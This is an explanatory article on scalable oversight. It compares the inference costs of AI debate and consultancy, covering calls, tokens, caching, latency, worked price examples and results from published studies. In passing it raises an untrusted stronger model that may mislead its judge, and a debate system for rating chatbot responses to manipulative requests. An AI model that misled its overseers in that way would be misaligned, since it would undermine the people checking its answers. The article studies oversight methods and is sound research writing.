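# The inference cost of debate and consultancy as ways of overseeing AI answers

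## How debate and consultancy work, and what inference costs consist of

Debate and consultancy are two ways to check the answers of an AI model that is more knowledgeable or more capable than its judge. In a debate, two AI models argue against each other before the judge, who then decides. In a consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The judge is either a person without the expertise to work out the answer or a smaller model standing in for that person. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working when AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

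Debate and consultancy both need more inference than asking a model for a single answer. Inference means running a trained model to get an output, and unlike training, it costs money for every question. If a debate costs several times as much as a single answer, whether one model could make better use of the extra money depends on what the user needs. Asking the same model five times and taking the most common reply might give a user more correct answers. It would not obviously help a user who already has an answer and cannot tell whether to believe it, because the other four replies come from the same untrusted source.

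### One question, six procedures

Suppose a judge must decide why the captain in a science-fiction story turns his ship around. The story is about 7,000 tokens long. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write. In English, a token is often a little shorter than a word.) The candidate answers are that the fuel is leaking (A), which is correct, and that a rival has bribed him (B). The stronger model can read the story, but the judge cannot. The captain is only an illustration, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put questions of this kind to human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement for debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Hiding the text is only one way to make a judge weaker. In some tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak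 LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a less capable model.

The procedure with the lowest inference cost is a direct answer, in which one model reads the question once and replies. If the judge answers directly, it reads only the question and two options about a story it has never seen, and more or less guesses. The stronger model also reads the story and probably answers A, but the judge then has only the model's word to rely on. These two direct answers differ in inference cost and quality, so a claim that debate costs some multiple of "a direct answer" needs to specify which model is answering.

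In assigned consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend. If it picks B, the consultant reads the story, the question and its assignment, and writes an argument for the bribe, with quotations. The judge reads the argument and might ask who paid the captain and where the text mentions it. The consultant reads the exchange so far and replies, and after some number of rounds the judge chooses A or B. Michael and colleagues introduced this procedure as a baseline for debate, to find out what the second debater adds. They were also worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that get high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Assigned consultancy is a worst case of this, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer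 half the time.

The inference cost of consultancy, the baseline, depends on how it is set up. Michael and colleagues let the judge end the session, and they doubled the consultant's length limit (to 1,500 characters a turn, against 750 for each debater) so that a round of either procedure could contain the same amount of argument. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, with 300 words per speech for a consultant and 150 for a debater. Like Kenton and colleagues, they also ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer. The second run was for the experiment, and someone using consultancy to answer the question about the captain would run it only once.

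In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it picks, rather than one assigned by coin toss. Roger (2024) proposed it in *Open consultancy* as a stronger baseline than assigned consultancy. In his version, the judge's reactions train the consultant, but after training the consultant's choice is the final answer, so there is no judge to add to the inference cost. Kenton and colleagues keep the judge at inference time, and "open consultancy" has that sense here.

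Debate adds an opponent. One model argues for the leaking fuel and the other for the bribe. Each debater reads the story, the question, its assigned answer and the transcript so far, then writes a speech. A round is one turn by each participant. If the turns are simultaneous, neither debater sees the other's current speech. If they are sequential, the second speaker can respond to the first immediately. At the end, the judge reads the question and the transcript, still without seeing the story, and decides. Khan and colleagues had model judges rule on each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite order, because such judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears on the page. Judging twice doubles the judge's cost but doesn't change the debaters' cost.

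Debate came before consultancy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in five steps: two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The game depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the bribe is made up, the opponent, who has read the same story, can point to the line about the fuel gauge. The paper proposed the game as a way to train models. It said that once the models had learned honesty this way, users could stop after the second step, where the agents state their answers, without running the debate. Most of the costs that concern a user arise only when the debate is run.

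Khan and colleagues call a debate interactive when the judge may also speak after each round. The judge can ask the second debater to name the rival, and both debaters read the request before they write again. The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran work this way. The judge starts by stating how likely each answer seems, comments after each round, and decides when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowers the judge's score.

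Proposer-critic debate doesn't need a list of possible answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own answer and argues for it. A critic reads the question and the answer, commits to agreeing or disagreeing, and gives reasons. Two rounds of speeches follow, and then the judge rules the answer correct or incorrect. Neither model has to defend a position it disagrees with, and both can win. If the proposer writes that the captain turned back for lack of fuel, the critic can agree, whereas an opponent in an assigned debate would have to argue against it. (In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, only one debater picks its side, and the other has to oppose it.) Unlike in a two-option debate, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, rejecting the proposer's answer leaves the judge with none. Someone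 must then either pay for another attempt or do without an answer.

### Two things called debate

A second family of methods is also called debate, and much of the research on inference cost is about these methods. In multi-agent debate, five copies of a model might each read the story and answer the question about the captain. Each copy then reads what the others wrote and revises its answer, perhaps more than once, and the user gets the majority answer. There is usually no weaker judge, and no copy has to defend a side. Elasky and colleagues distinguish their work from these methods, which they describe as round-robin discussion with majority voting to improve factuality or reasoning.

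Multi-agent debate succeeds if the group answers better than one model would have, whereas an oversight debate succeeds if a judge who could not have answered alone reaches a trustworthy verdict. A result about one therefore doesn't automatically hold for the other. If five copies of a model gained nothing from reading one another's answers, that would count against multi-agent debate, but a judge who has never seen the story might still gain from hearing an objection to the bribe theory. Similarly, if a judge learned a great deal from quotations, that wouldn't show that multi-agent debate works, because the debaters had the whole story from the start and may have learned nothing from them.

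In both families, participants re-read a transcript that grows with every round. The total number of tokens can therefore rise even when a method generates about as many tokens as a rival, as *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) points out for multi-agent debate.

### What the buyer pays for

The unit of work is the call, which is one request to one model. A model keeps nothing between calls, so a debater in its third round must be sent the rules, the story and the transcript again. All of this is input. The text the model writes is output, and providers charge more per token for it. The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens for a large and a small model from each company, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list.

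| Model | Input | Input read again from cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small, prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (large, short context) | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small, short context) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output costs five times as much as input in every row. Anthropic's large model costs forty times as much as its small one, and OpenAI's costs a hundred times as much. A small model judging a debate between two large ones therefore adds very little to the total cost. Token prices don't include the time a human judge spends reading. Very long prompts can also raise the price per token. OpenAI doubles Astra's input price in its long-context tier and raises the output price by half, and Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

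Much of a model's output never reaches the reader, because current models commonly reason at length before they reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the caller can't see these reasoning tokens, but they take up room in the model's context window and are billed. A contributor to OpenAI's user forum gives an example in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*: if a model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 300 for its answer, OpenAI charges for about 3,300 output tokens. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, according to its *Extended thinking*, although the caller sees at most a summary.

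Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both gave their debaters a private space for reasoning, which neither the opponent nor the judge can read. If a debater running on Claude Opus 5.5 reads the 7,000-token story, reasons for 3,000 tokens and writes a 300-token speech, then at list prices the reading costs 2.8 cents, the reasoning 6 cents and the speech 0.6 cents. The judge sees only the speech. A word limit on speeches, such as the 150 words in Khan et al., keeps transcripts short for the judge but doesn't limit the reasoning, so the length of a transcript is a poor guide to what the debate cost.

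Caching lowers the cost of sending the same text again, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge a fraction of the input price. For Opus 5.5, the first reading of the story, with storage for five minutes, costs 3.5 cents instead of 2.8, and each further reading within that time costs 0.14 cents. A human judge who takes time to think between rounds may make it necessary to store the text for an hour, which costs twice the normal input price. The provider can also reuse only text that is unchanged. Khan and colleagues show each debater the transcript with its own speeches first, so the two transcripts are ordered differently and the debaters could share little of the cache beyond the rules and the story.

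Besides costing money, inference takes time. The delay depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of calls in which each must wait for the one before. Two simultaneous speeches can run in parallel and take as long as the slower one, while the times for sequential speeches add up, as do those for the judge's questions in a consultancy or an interactive debate. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode on Opus 5.5 that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly, and half price for work that it may process in batches when convenient. Someone labelling ten thousand answers can send all the first-round speeches as one batch and wait for them before sending the second, but a user waiting at a screen needs the answer sooner.

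No single number covers inference cost. In *PACE*, a method for comparing multi-model systems with single models, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) tracks six quantities without adding them together: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. He also logs cached and uncached input separately, and asks for any report of delay to state what ran in parallel. An overhead ratio divides a quantity's value for an answer under some protocol by its value for a stated direct answer, and the ratio can differ considerably between quantities. A debate with heavy caching may have a high ratio for tokens but a moderate one for money.

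### Spending the same money on one model

One simpler way to spend the same money is best-of-n, in which a model produces n outputs for the same prompt, a selector scores them, and the highest-scoring output is kept. The selector is usually a model too, so its calls add to the inference cost, and its instructions determine what counts as "best". Khan and colleagues use best-of-n inside the debate: a debater drafts its speech up to sixteen times, and a preference model picks the draft that a judge would find most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues draw four drafts and have the debating model choose. Both approaches multiply the cost of the debate. As an alternative to debate, best-of-n would instead draw n answers to the original question and keep the one most likely to be correct. The result would then depend on how well the selector can recognise a correct answer, and a weak judge acting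 as selector would face the same difficulty that debate was meant to address.

Self-consistency needs no selector. The model answers the question several times independently, and the most common answer is chosen. Counting the answers requires no further model call, and the samples can run in parallel, so the delay is roughly that of the slowest call. Voting works when answers are easy to compare, such as letters or numbers. It doesn't work for essays, or for computer programs, since two correct programs may not have a line in common. For outputs of that kind, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares a debate with a system in which one further call reads all the samples and selects or combines them. That call acts as a selector, so it uses additional tokens and can make mistakes.

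Voting also removes only errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model misreads the story the same way each time, or has some reason to mislead, the bribe will win the vote by a large majority.

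## Estimating calls, tokens and delay from the rules of each protocol

The rules of a debate or a consultancy set the number of turns, the length of the speeches and who reads what, so we can work out most of the inference cost before running anything. We start with four variables: R is the number of rounds, L is the length of a debater's speech in tokens, S is the length of any document that only the arguing models see, and H is the number of reasoning tokens that a model writes before each reply.

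### Tokens written and tokens read

In a simultaneous debate, each debater gives R speeches of L tokens, so the two of them write 2RL tokens. From the second round on, each debater also reads all the speeches from earlier rounds, which is 2L tokens in round two, 4L in round three, and so on. Over R rounds this comes to LR(R − 1) tokens for one debater and 2LR(R − 1) for both. The judge then reads the whole transcript once, which adds another 2RL tokens.

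In a debate with three rounds and 200-token speeches, the debaters write 1,200 tokens and reread 2,400, and the judge reads 1,200. A speech of 200 tokens is about 150 words, the most that Khan and colleagues allow a debater. If the debaters speak in sequence, the second speaker in each round also reads the speech that has just ended, which adds L tokens per round, or 600 over three rounds.

The amount of transcript that debaters reread grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so going from three rounds to six multiplies it by five. This growth hardly matters when the question is about a document, because each debater receives the whole document again in every round. That makes 2RS tokens, or 42,000 for a 7,000-token story over three rounds. The transcript would become longer than the story only after 36 rounds. Rereading the transcript matters much sooner in the mathematics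 and logic tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, which have no article. In those tasks, debaters reread more text than they write from the third round on.

Hidden reasoning adds 2RH tokens for the debaters and H for the judge. Later calls don't take it as input, so its total grows only in proportion to the number of calls.

For consultancy, let C be the length of each speech by the consultant and Q the length of each question from the judge. The judge asks a question after every round except the last, after which it gives a verdict. The consultant rereads all earlier speeches and questions before each new speech. The judge reads the transcript so far before each question and before the verdict, so R times in total, whereas in a plain debate it reads the transcript only once. The table gives the totals for three rounds, with C set to 400 tokens (Khan and colleagues' limit of 300 words) and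 Q assumed to be 50 tokens.

| Tokens, leaving out hidden reasoning | Debate, simultaneous | In the example | Consultancy | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches and questions written | 2RL | 1,200 | RC + (R − 1)Q | 1,300 |
| Transcript reread by the arguing models | 2LR(R − 1) | 2,400 | (C + Q)R(R − 1)/2 | 1,350 |
| Transcript read by the judge | 2RL | 1,200 | CR(R + 1)/2 + QR(R − 1)/2 | 2,550 |
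| Document read by the arguing models | 2RS | 42,000 | RS | 21,000 |
| Total | | 46,800 | | 26,200 |

If the consultant's speeches are twice as long as a debater's, the two protocols involve exactly the same amount of transcript reading, apart from the judge's questions. It comes to 2LR² tokens in both. What differs is who does the reading. At three rounds the debaters do two thirds of it in a debate, while in a consultancy the judge does two thirds, and the judge is usually the cheaper model. Most of the saving from consultancy comes from somewhere else, namely that one model reads the document instead of two. (Kenton and colleagues prompt consultants and debaters alike to stay within 150 words. That makes their consultancies cheaper still, but it also gives the judge only half as much argument as a debate with the same number of rounds.)

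### Calls in two published set-ups

With one draft per speech, a three-round debate takes seven calls, six for the speeches and one for the verdict. A three-round consultancy takes six calls, with three for the speeches, two for the questions and one for the verdict. Published experiments use many more calls because the models draft each speech several times. The totals below are derived by multiplying out the published settings.

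Kenton and colleagues use four drafts per speech and one more call to choose among them. At five calls per speech, a debate with six speeches takes 30 calls, plus one for the verdict. They describe this best-of-4 step only for debaters, so a consultancy in their study takes six calls, or twelve for the two runs with opposite assignments. A debate therefore takes about five times as many calls as a single consultancy, and nearly all of the difference comes from the best-of-4 step.

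To have each question judged with the answers in both orders, the study generated a new debate for the reverse order, which brings the total to 62 calls. The whole study took about 5 million calls for nine tasks of 128 questions each, or about 4,300 per question. A user would need far fewer, since the study ran the same questions through several protocols, judge models and settings.

The debates in Khan and colleagues are about ten times larger. To get sixteen usable drafts of each speech, their code generates 48, because it rejects drafts outside the word limits (70 to 150 words for a debater). A preference model then scores the sixteen one at a time. It reads the transcript with one draft and a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."), and outputs a single token, A or B. The draft's score is the probability the model gives to the debater's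 own letter. A debate has six speeches, so it takes 288 drafts, 96 scores and two passes by the judge, or 386 outputs in all.

The same sampling applied to their consultants, which gives 195 outputs for one consultancy with a single verdict.

| Three rounds | Drafts | Selection or scoring | Judge | Total outputs | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, one draft | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
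| Debate, sequential, one draft | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Interactive debate, one draft | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Consultancy, one draft (as in Kenton and colleagues) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Debate, Kenton and colleagues | 24 | 6 | 1 | 31 | 7 |
| Debate, Khan and colleagues | 288 | 96 | 2 | 386 | 7 |
| Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | 144 | 48 | 3 | 195 | 9 |

A "call" can mean either a request to the provider or a single draft. Khan and colleagues' code asks for all the drafts of a speech with one prompt. If the provider can return 48 drafts per request, 288 drafts take only six requests, and the whole debate takes 104 requests. Anyone who reports a number of calls should state which meaning they are using, because the provider may charge for the prompt once per request but charges for every draft.

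Khan and colleagues had to run each interactive debate twice to get a ruling in both orders. Their interactive prompts identify the debaters and answers by name and letter, so the judge could not rule again on the finished transcript with the sides swapped.

### How many steps have to wait

The last column of the table gives the length of the critical path in calls. In a simultaneous debate, the two speeches of each round run in parallel, so R rounds and a verdict take R + 1 steps. A consultancy alternates between consultant and judge and takes 2R steps, while a sequential debate takes 2R + 1. With three rounds and one draft per speech, a simultaneous debate takes four steps, a consultancy six and a sequential debate seven, compared with one for a direct answer. In the example above, a consultancy therefore has a longer critical path than a simultaneous debate, even though it uses little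 more than half the tokens.

Drafting can change which protocol takes longer. Four drafts can be generated in parallel, but choosing among them has to wait until all are finished, so best-of-n adds one step to every round, whatever the value of n. The debates of Kenton and colleagues have a critical path of seven steps, and their consultancies have one of six. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 would quadruple the number of drafts without lengthening the critical path, as long as the user can run sixteen calls at once.

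Khan and colleagues tried another way of improving speeches, in which a critic comments on the chosen draft and the debater rewrites it. They count four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites as sixteen calls, the same as best-of-16, leaving out the scoring. But their algorithm takes each speech through six stages: draft, select, criticise, select, rewrite, select. Three rounds and a verdict therefore take 19 steps, against seven for best-of-16, so two methods with the same number of calls can differ greatly in delay.

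Counting steps gives only a rough estimate of the delay, since a one-line question takes less time to write than a speech with 3,000 tokens of reasoning behind it. Khan and colleagues' human judges typically waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round, so a judge who asks two questions in a three-round interactive debate would wait one to two minutes in total. In a static debate, the transcript is ready before the judge starts.

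### A priced example

Suppose two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 debate the 7,000-token story for three rounds. Each speech is 150 words long and drafted only once, and each call uses 500 tokens of hidden reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 judges once, also with 500 tokens of reasoning.

At the list prices given earlier, reading the story six times costs 16.8 cents, rereading the transcript costs 1.0 cent, and the speeches with their reasoning cost 8.4 cents. The judge costs less than 0.05 cents. The debate costs 26.2 cents in total. One direct answer from Opus, with the same 500 tokens of reasoning, costs 3.8 cents, so the debate's overhead ratio is 6.9. A consultancy with 300-word speeches costs 14.4 cents, a ratio of 3.8. These totals exclude the instructions, which run to several hundred tokens in Khan and colleagues' prompts and would add one to two cents to the debate.

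The ratio of 6.9 reflects the six turns in a three-round debate. Each turn is much like a direct answer with a speech added, since the debater has to read the story and reason about it. As a rule of thumb, a debate of R rounds costs somewhat more than 2R direct answers from the debating model, and a consultancy somewhat more than R. Even an expensive model judge, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, would add only 0.7 cents and bring the ratio to 7.1.

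Using a human judge is much more expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in more than a thousand hours of work, and paid $35 an hour. Each judgement therefore took at least nine minutes on average and cost about $5.40, roughly twenty times the cost of the model calls in this example.

The rule of thumb also depends on prices, caching and reasoning length. The next table varies these one at a time and shows the overhead ratio relative to the direct answer in brackets.

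| | Direct answer, strong model | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 as judge | $0.038 | $0.144 (3.8) | $0.262 (6.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna as judge | $0.095 | $0.360 (3.8) | $0.654 (6.9) |
| Opus 5.5, story cached between rounds | $0.038 | $0.098 (2.6) | $0.170 (4.5) |
| Opus 5.5, 3,000 reasoning tokens per call | $0.088 | $0.298 (3.4) | $0.563 (6.4) |

Switching to GPT-6 Astra multiplies the bills by 2.5 but doesn't change the ratios between them, because both companies charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

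Caching lowers the cost of the debate to 17 cents, assuming that each debater stores its own copy of the story for five minutes and rereads it twice at the reduced price. Sharing one copy could save a few cents more, but Khan and colleagues' prompt would need to put the story before the debater's name and assigned answer, which currently come first. This is because a cache matches prompts only up to the first difference.

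If a user has many questions about the same story, caching can raise the ratio instead. If the story comes first in every prompt and is already in the cache, a direct answer costs only 1.1 cents, because most of its cost was for input tokens. The debate's cost falls only to about 10 cents, because caching doesn't reduce the price of output tokens, so the ratio rises to 9.

Longer reasoning increases token use in every column and slightly lowers the overhead ratio, as long as the model that answers directly reasons just as long. If the debaters reason for 3,000 tokens per call and the direct model for 500, the ratio is almost 15, but it falls to 3 if those lengths are swapped. Anyone who quotes an overhead ratio for reasoning models therefore has to report how long the models reasoned both in the oversight protocol and when answering directly.

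An actual bill offers a rough check on the arithmetic. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the code of Khan and colleagues on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and best-of-n switched off. He ran six procedures: a direct answer without the story, a direct answer with it, a consultancy for the correct answer, a consultancy for the incorrect answer, a debate, and an interactive debate. The run took about four hours and cost about $60. At three rounds each, the formulas predict 19 readings of the story per question (none, one, three, three, six and six), or about 5.3 million tokens of story for the 40 questions. Dividing $60 by those tokens alone gives about $11 per million, close to the $10 that OpenAI now charges for input to GPT-6 Astra, so reading the story at the price of a large model is enough to account for a bill of this size. Dividing the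 bill in proportion to the readings puts each debate at about 47 cents.

### Seven times what?

The ratios so far compare a debate with a direct answer from the strong model. We can also compare it with the judge answering alone. If Haiku reads a 100-token question without the story and reasons for 500 tokens, its answer costs about a fortieth of a cent, so the 26-cent debate costs about a thousand times as much. If Haiku reads the story too, the ratio is about 275. If the judge is another copy of Opus that isn't allowed to see the story, much as Khan and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo, the ratio is 27.

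The same kind of debate therefore costs 7, 27, 275 or 1,000 times as much as just asking for an answer, depending on whether the strong model or the judge is asked and what it may read. All four figures are valid, but they suit different purposes. The comparison with the strong model is for a user who could accept that model's answer and wants to know what checking it costs. A researcher who wants to know what it costs to improve the judge's verdict should use the comparison with the judge alone.

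In 2024 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked Claude for a rough estimate of the costs in Kenton and colleagues' set-up, and published the result. By this estimate, if all the models cost about the same, consultancy costs 6 to 8 times as much as asking the question directly, debate 8 to 10 times and the open versions 7 to 11 times. (One of the study's authors replied that the intended use was training, which spreads the cost over many later answers.) These figures are higher than the 3.8 and 6.9 in the example, but they rest on different assumptions. With a judge as expensive as the debaters, a 200-token question, no document and 150-word speeches from every participant, the formulas give about 8 for consultancy and between 10 and 11 for debate. So the estimate is reasonable for a question that stands alone. It is less suitable for a question about a long story, because a cheap judge who never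 reads the story accounts for half the calls in a consultancy but almost none of the cost.

In the estimate, asking the question with the article also costs only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much as asking it without. That can hold for a short passage, but for a 7,000-token story and 500 tokens of reasoning, the factor at Opus prices is 3.7.

For the open versions, Kenton and colleagues reused existing runs in which a consultant or debater happened to argue for the answer that the model gives when asked directly. A user has no such runs to draw on, so the model has to choose its side. If it does so in a separate call, that adds the equivalent of one direct answer, which would raise the ratios in the example from 3.8 to 4.8 and from 6.9 to 7.9. If the consultant chooses its side while writing its first speech, the choice adds almost nothing.

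### Why best-of-n does not multiply the whole bill

Under best-of-n, the 2024 estimate multiplies everything by the number of drafts, which overstates the cost when the drafts share one prompt. All the drafts of a speech start from the same story and transcript, so a provider that returns several outputs to one request can charge for that input once, and only the output has to be generated n times.

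In the example, reading the story costs 2.8 cents per turn, and writing a speech with its reasoning costs 1.4 cents. One draft therefore costs 4.2 cents. Four drafts cost 8.4 cents, only twice as much, because the reading is charged once. Sixteen drafts cost 25.2 cents, six times as much as one. If reading costs I and writing one draft costs O, then n drafts multiply the cost of a turn by (I + nO)/(I + O). This multiplier is close to n only when writing a draft costs much more than reading the story. With 3,000 reasoning tokens per draft, sixteen drafts cost more than eleven times as much as one. If the user has to send sixteen separate requests, caching keeps most of the saving, since every reading after the first costs a twentieth of the normal price.

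Choosing among the drafts usually adds little to the cost. The selection prompt in Kenton and colleagues is the judge's prompt with a different final request, so it contains the transcript and the four drafts but not the article. Over a whole debate on the 7,000-token story, selection would add about 3 cents at Opus prices. With best-of-4, the debate would cost 54 cents, roughly twice the price with one draft per speech.

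For the settings of Khan and colleagues, multiplying by sixteen gives a total of $4.19. Adding up the individual charges, with each speech's prompt charged once and Haiku scoring the drafts, gives $4.22. The totals are close because two errors in the first method happen to cancel. It counts the cost of reading each prompt sixteen times, and it leaves out the 32 surplus drafts that the code generates for each speech. By either method, a debate that costs about as much as seven direct answers with one draft per speech costs about as much as 110 with this much sampling. Using Opus instead of Haiku to score the drafts would add at least 23 cents.

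## Costs recorded in working systems, and ways to stop early

The formulas so far assume a fixed speech length and a fixed number of rounds. In practice both vary by question, so measuring the real cost requires a log of tokens and calls. Such logs exist for the systems below. In all of them several models discuss a judgement or an answer, though most are multi-agent debates rather than oversight debates.

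### A jury that costs less than one judge

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models look for mistakes in 200 long solutions to competition mathematics problems, in which human experts had already marked the faulty steps. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, acted as jurors, and each independently read a solution and listed its faults. Either consolidation or deliberation followed. In consolidation, a fourth call read the solution and the three lists, then merged the lists. In deliberation, a moderator that saw only the discussion called on one juror at a time to defend or give up a claim, and the juror reread the problem and the solution before replying.

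| All 200 solutions | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Jury, consolidation | Jury, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Input tokens | 1.3 million | 5.0 million | 15.8 million |
| Output tokens | 2.9 million | 9.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Cost at list prices | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

(Balanced F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a judge finds most of the faulty steps and also leaves most of the sound ones alone.)

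With deliberation, the jury used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus and 10.9 times as many calls, yet it cost less than a sixth as much. The saving comes entirely from the price per token. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, against $0.15 and $0.62 for gpt-oss. At Opus prices, the same deliberation would have cost about $481, or six times as much as Opus alone. If the four calls in a consolidation cost roughly the same, a single juror would cost about $1.60 for the 200 solutions. Deliberation costs nearly eight times that, which is about the overhead we would expect from the arithmetic.

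Much of the discussion may also be unnecessary. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that keeping every fault listed by any juror captured most of the gain, using three calls per solution instead of about eleven. Deliberation scored higher than pooling the lists in four of the six juries they tried, and lower in the other two. It also removes duplicates and settles contradictions, which the score doesn't measure. But about nine of its calls must run one after another, while the three lists can all be produced at the same time.

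### What each further round adds

The system in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to oversight debate. It decides whether a chatbot's response to a manipulative request was harmful. A critic argues that the response is unsafe, a defender offers a more innocent reading, and a judge gives a risk score. All three roles run on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. Before the debate, the system filters out obvious refusals and picks five aspects of safety for both sides to address.

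The next table gives the cost per response, which Lin and colleagues calculated from logged tokens and prices in July and August 2025. Agreement is Cohen's kappa between the verdicts and human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Maximum rounds | Cost ($0.0001) | Added by the last round | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | | 0.571 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 1.63 | 0.696 |
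| 2 | 3.60 | 0.73 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 0.53 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 4.36 | 0.23 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 0.30 | 0.722 |

Agreement is highest at three rounds, but the differences among the last three rows are small and have no error margins. A safer conclusion is that the first round brings about three quarters of the improvement and that rounds after the third don't seem to help.

In the table, later rounds cost less than earlier ones, although they should cost more because debaters reread a growing transcript. The likely reason is that the system ends a debate early if the critic and the defender name the same risk level, or if a new speech largely repeats an old one. The five-round row therefore covers debates that were allowed five rounds, and probably few of them used all five. If every debate ran to its limit, going from three rounds to five would raise the cost of the debate itself by at least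 two thirds, but in the table it rises by less than a fifth.

As with the jury, whether the debate looks expensive depends on the baseline. Three rounds cost 46% as much as one call to GPT-4o, which agreed slightly better with the human labels (0.759). The full system costs 6.9 times as much as Qwen3-14B judging in a single stage, without debate, filters or chosen aspects, and raises agreement from 0.520 to 0.733.

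### A test after every round

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, replaces such rules of thumb with the sequential probability ratio test, a method that statisticians also use to monitor clinical trials. It takes in observations one at a time and stops once they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. The observation here is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the debaters' positions agree, which an additional model gives after each round. (Morandi calls this model a judge, but it doesn't rule on which answer is right, so "scorer" is clearer.) The procedure has five steps:

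1. Run full-length debates on some questions with known answers. Fit one probability curve, f₀, to the agreement scores from debates that ended in a wrong answer, and another, f₁, to the scores from debates that ended in a right one.
2. In a new debate, get the score s after each round and calculate log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)). The result is positive if a score like this is more typical of debates that end well.
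3. Add the result to a running total.
4. Stop and return the answer if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α). Stop and report a lack of consensus if it falls to log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the tolerated risk of accepting a debate that has not usefully converged, and β is the tolerated risk of giving up on one that has. With both at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94.
5. Otherwise hold another round, up to a cap of eight.

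In Morandi's worked example, f₀ has a mean of 0.37 and f₁ a mean of 0.67. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total and ends the debate, while a first score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and ends it without consensus. By the same formula, a first score of 0.60 adds only 0.9, so the debate continues. A second score of 0.75 would then add 2.9, bringing the total to 3.8 and ending the debate.

The guarantee on error rates holds only if the scores are independent, which they are not, because the debaters have read each other's earlier answers. The effect was fairly small in Morandi's simulations, where strongly correlated scores led to error rates of about 7% instead of the intended 5%.

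Morandi tried the test on debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| | Calls per question | Seconds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one answer each, then a vote | 3 | 10.0 | 99.0% |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 15 | 42.2 | 99.0% |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 4.06 | 12.1 | 97.0% |
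| MMLU, one answer each, then a vote | 3 | 12.0 | 94.4% |
| MMLU, five rounds | 15 | 52.5 | 93.8% |
| MMLU, sequential test | 31.96 | 116.1 | 94.2% |

On GSM8K, the test cut the number of calls 3.7-fold. Scores there averaged 0.85 in debates that ended in a right answer and 0.38 in the others, so one round was nearly always enough. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, because debaters choosing among four letters tend to settle on the same one whether or not it is correct, and agreement is near-perfect in both cases. Each score therefore adds almost nothing to the total, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the cap of eight rounds. Running eight rounds instead of five multiplies the number of calls by 1.6, and the scorer adds a fourth call to the three in each round, which increases the number by a further third. As a result, the test used 2.1 times as many calls on MMLU as the five-round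 debate.

Morandi calibrated the test on 40 questions for each benchmark, which comes to 1,280 calls per benchmark at eight rounds of four calls per question. On GSM8K the test saves about 11 calls per question, so it makes up for the calibration calls after about 120 questions. Calibration can prevent the loss on MMLU, because someone who sees that the two curves coincide can choose not to use the test.

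None of the accuracy differences in the table is statistically significant. Taking a vote among three independent answers did as well as either kind of debate and used the least compute. On GSM8K, then, the test mostly cut rounds that had no visible benefit.

### Fixed cutoffs, trained moderators and selective debate

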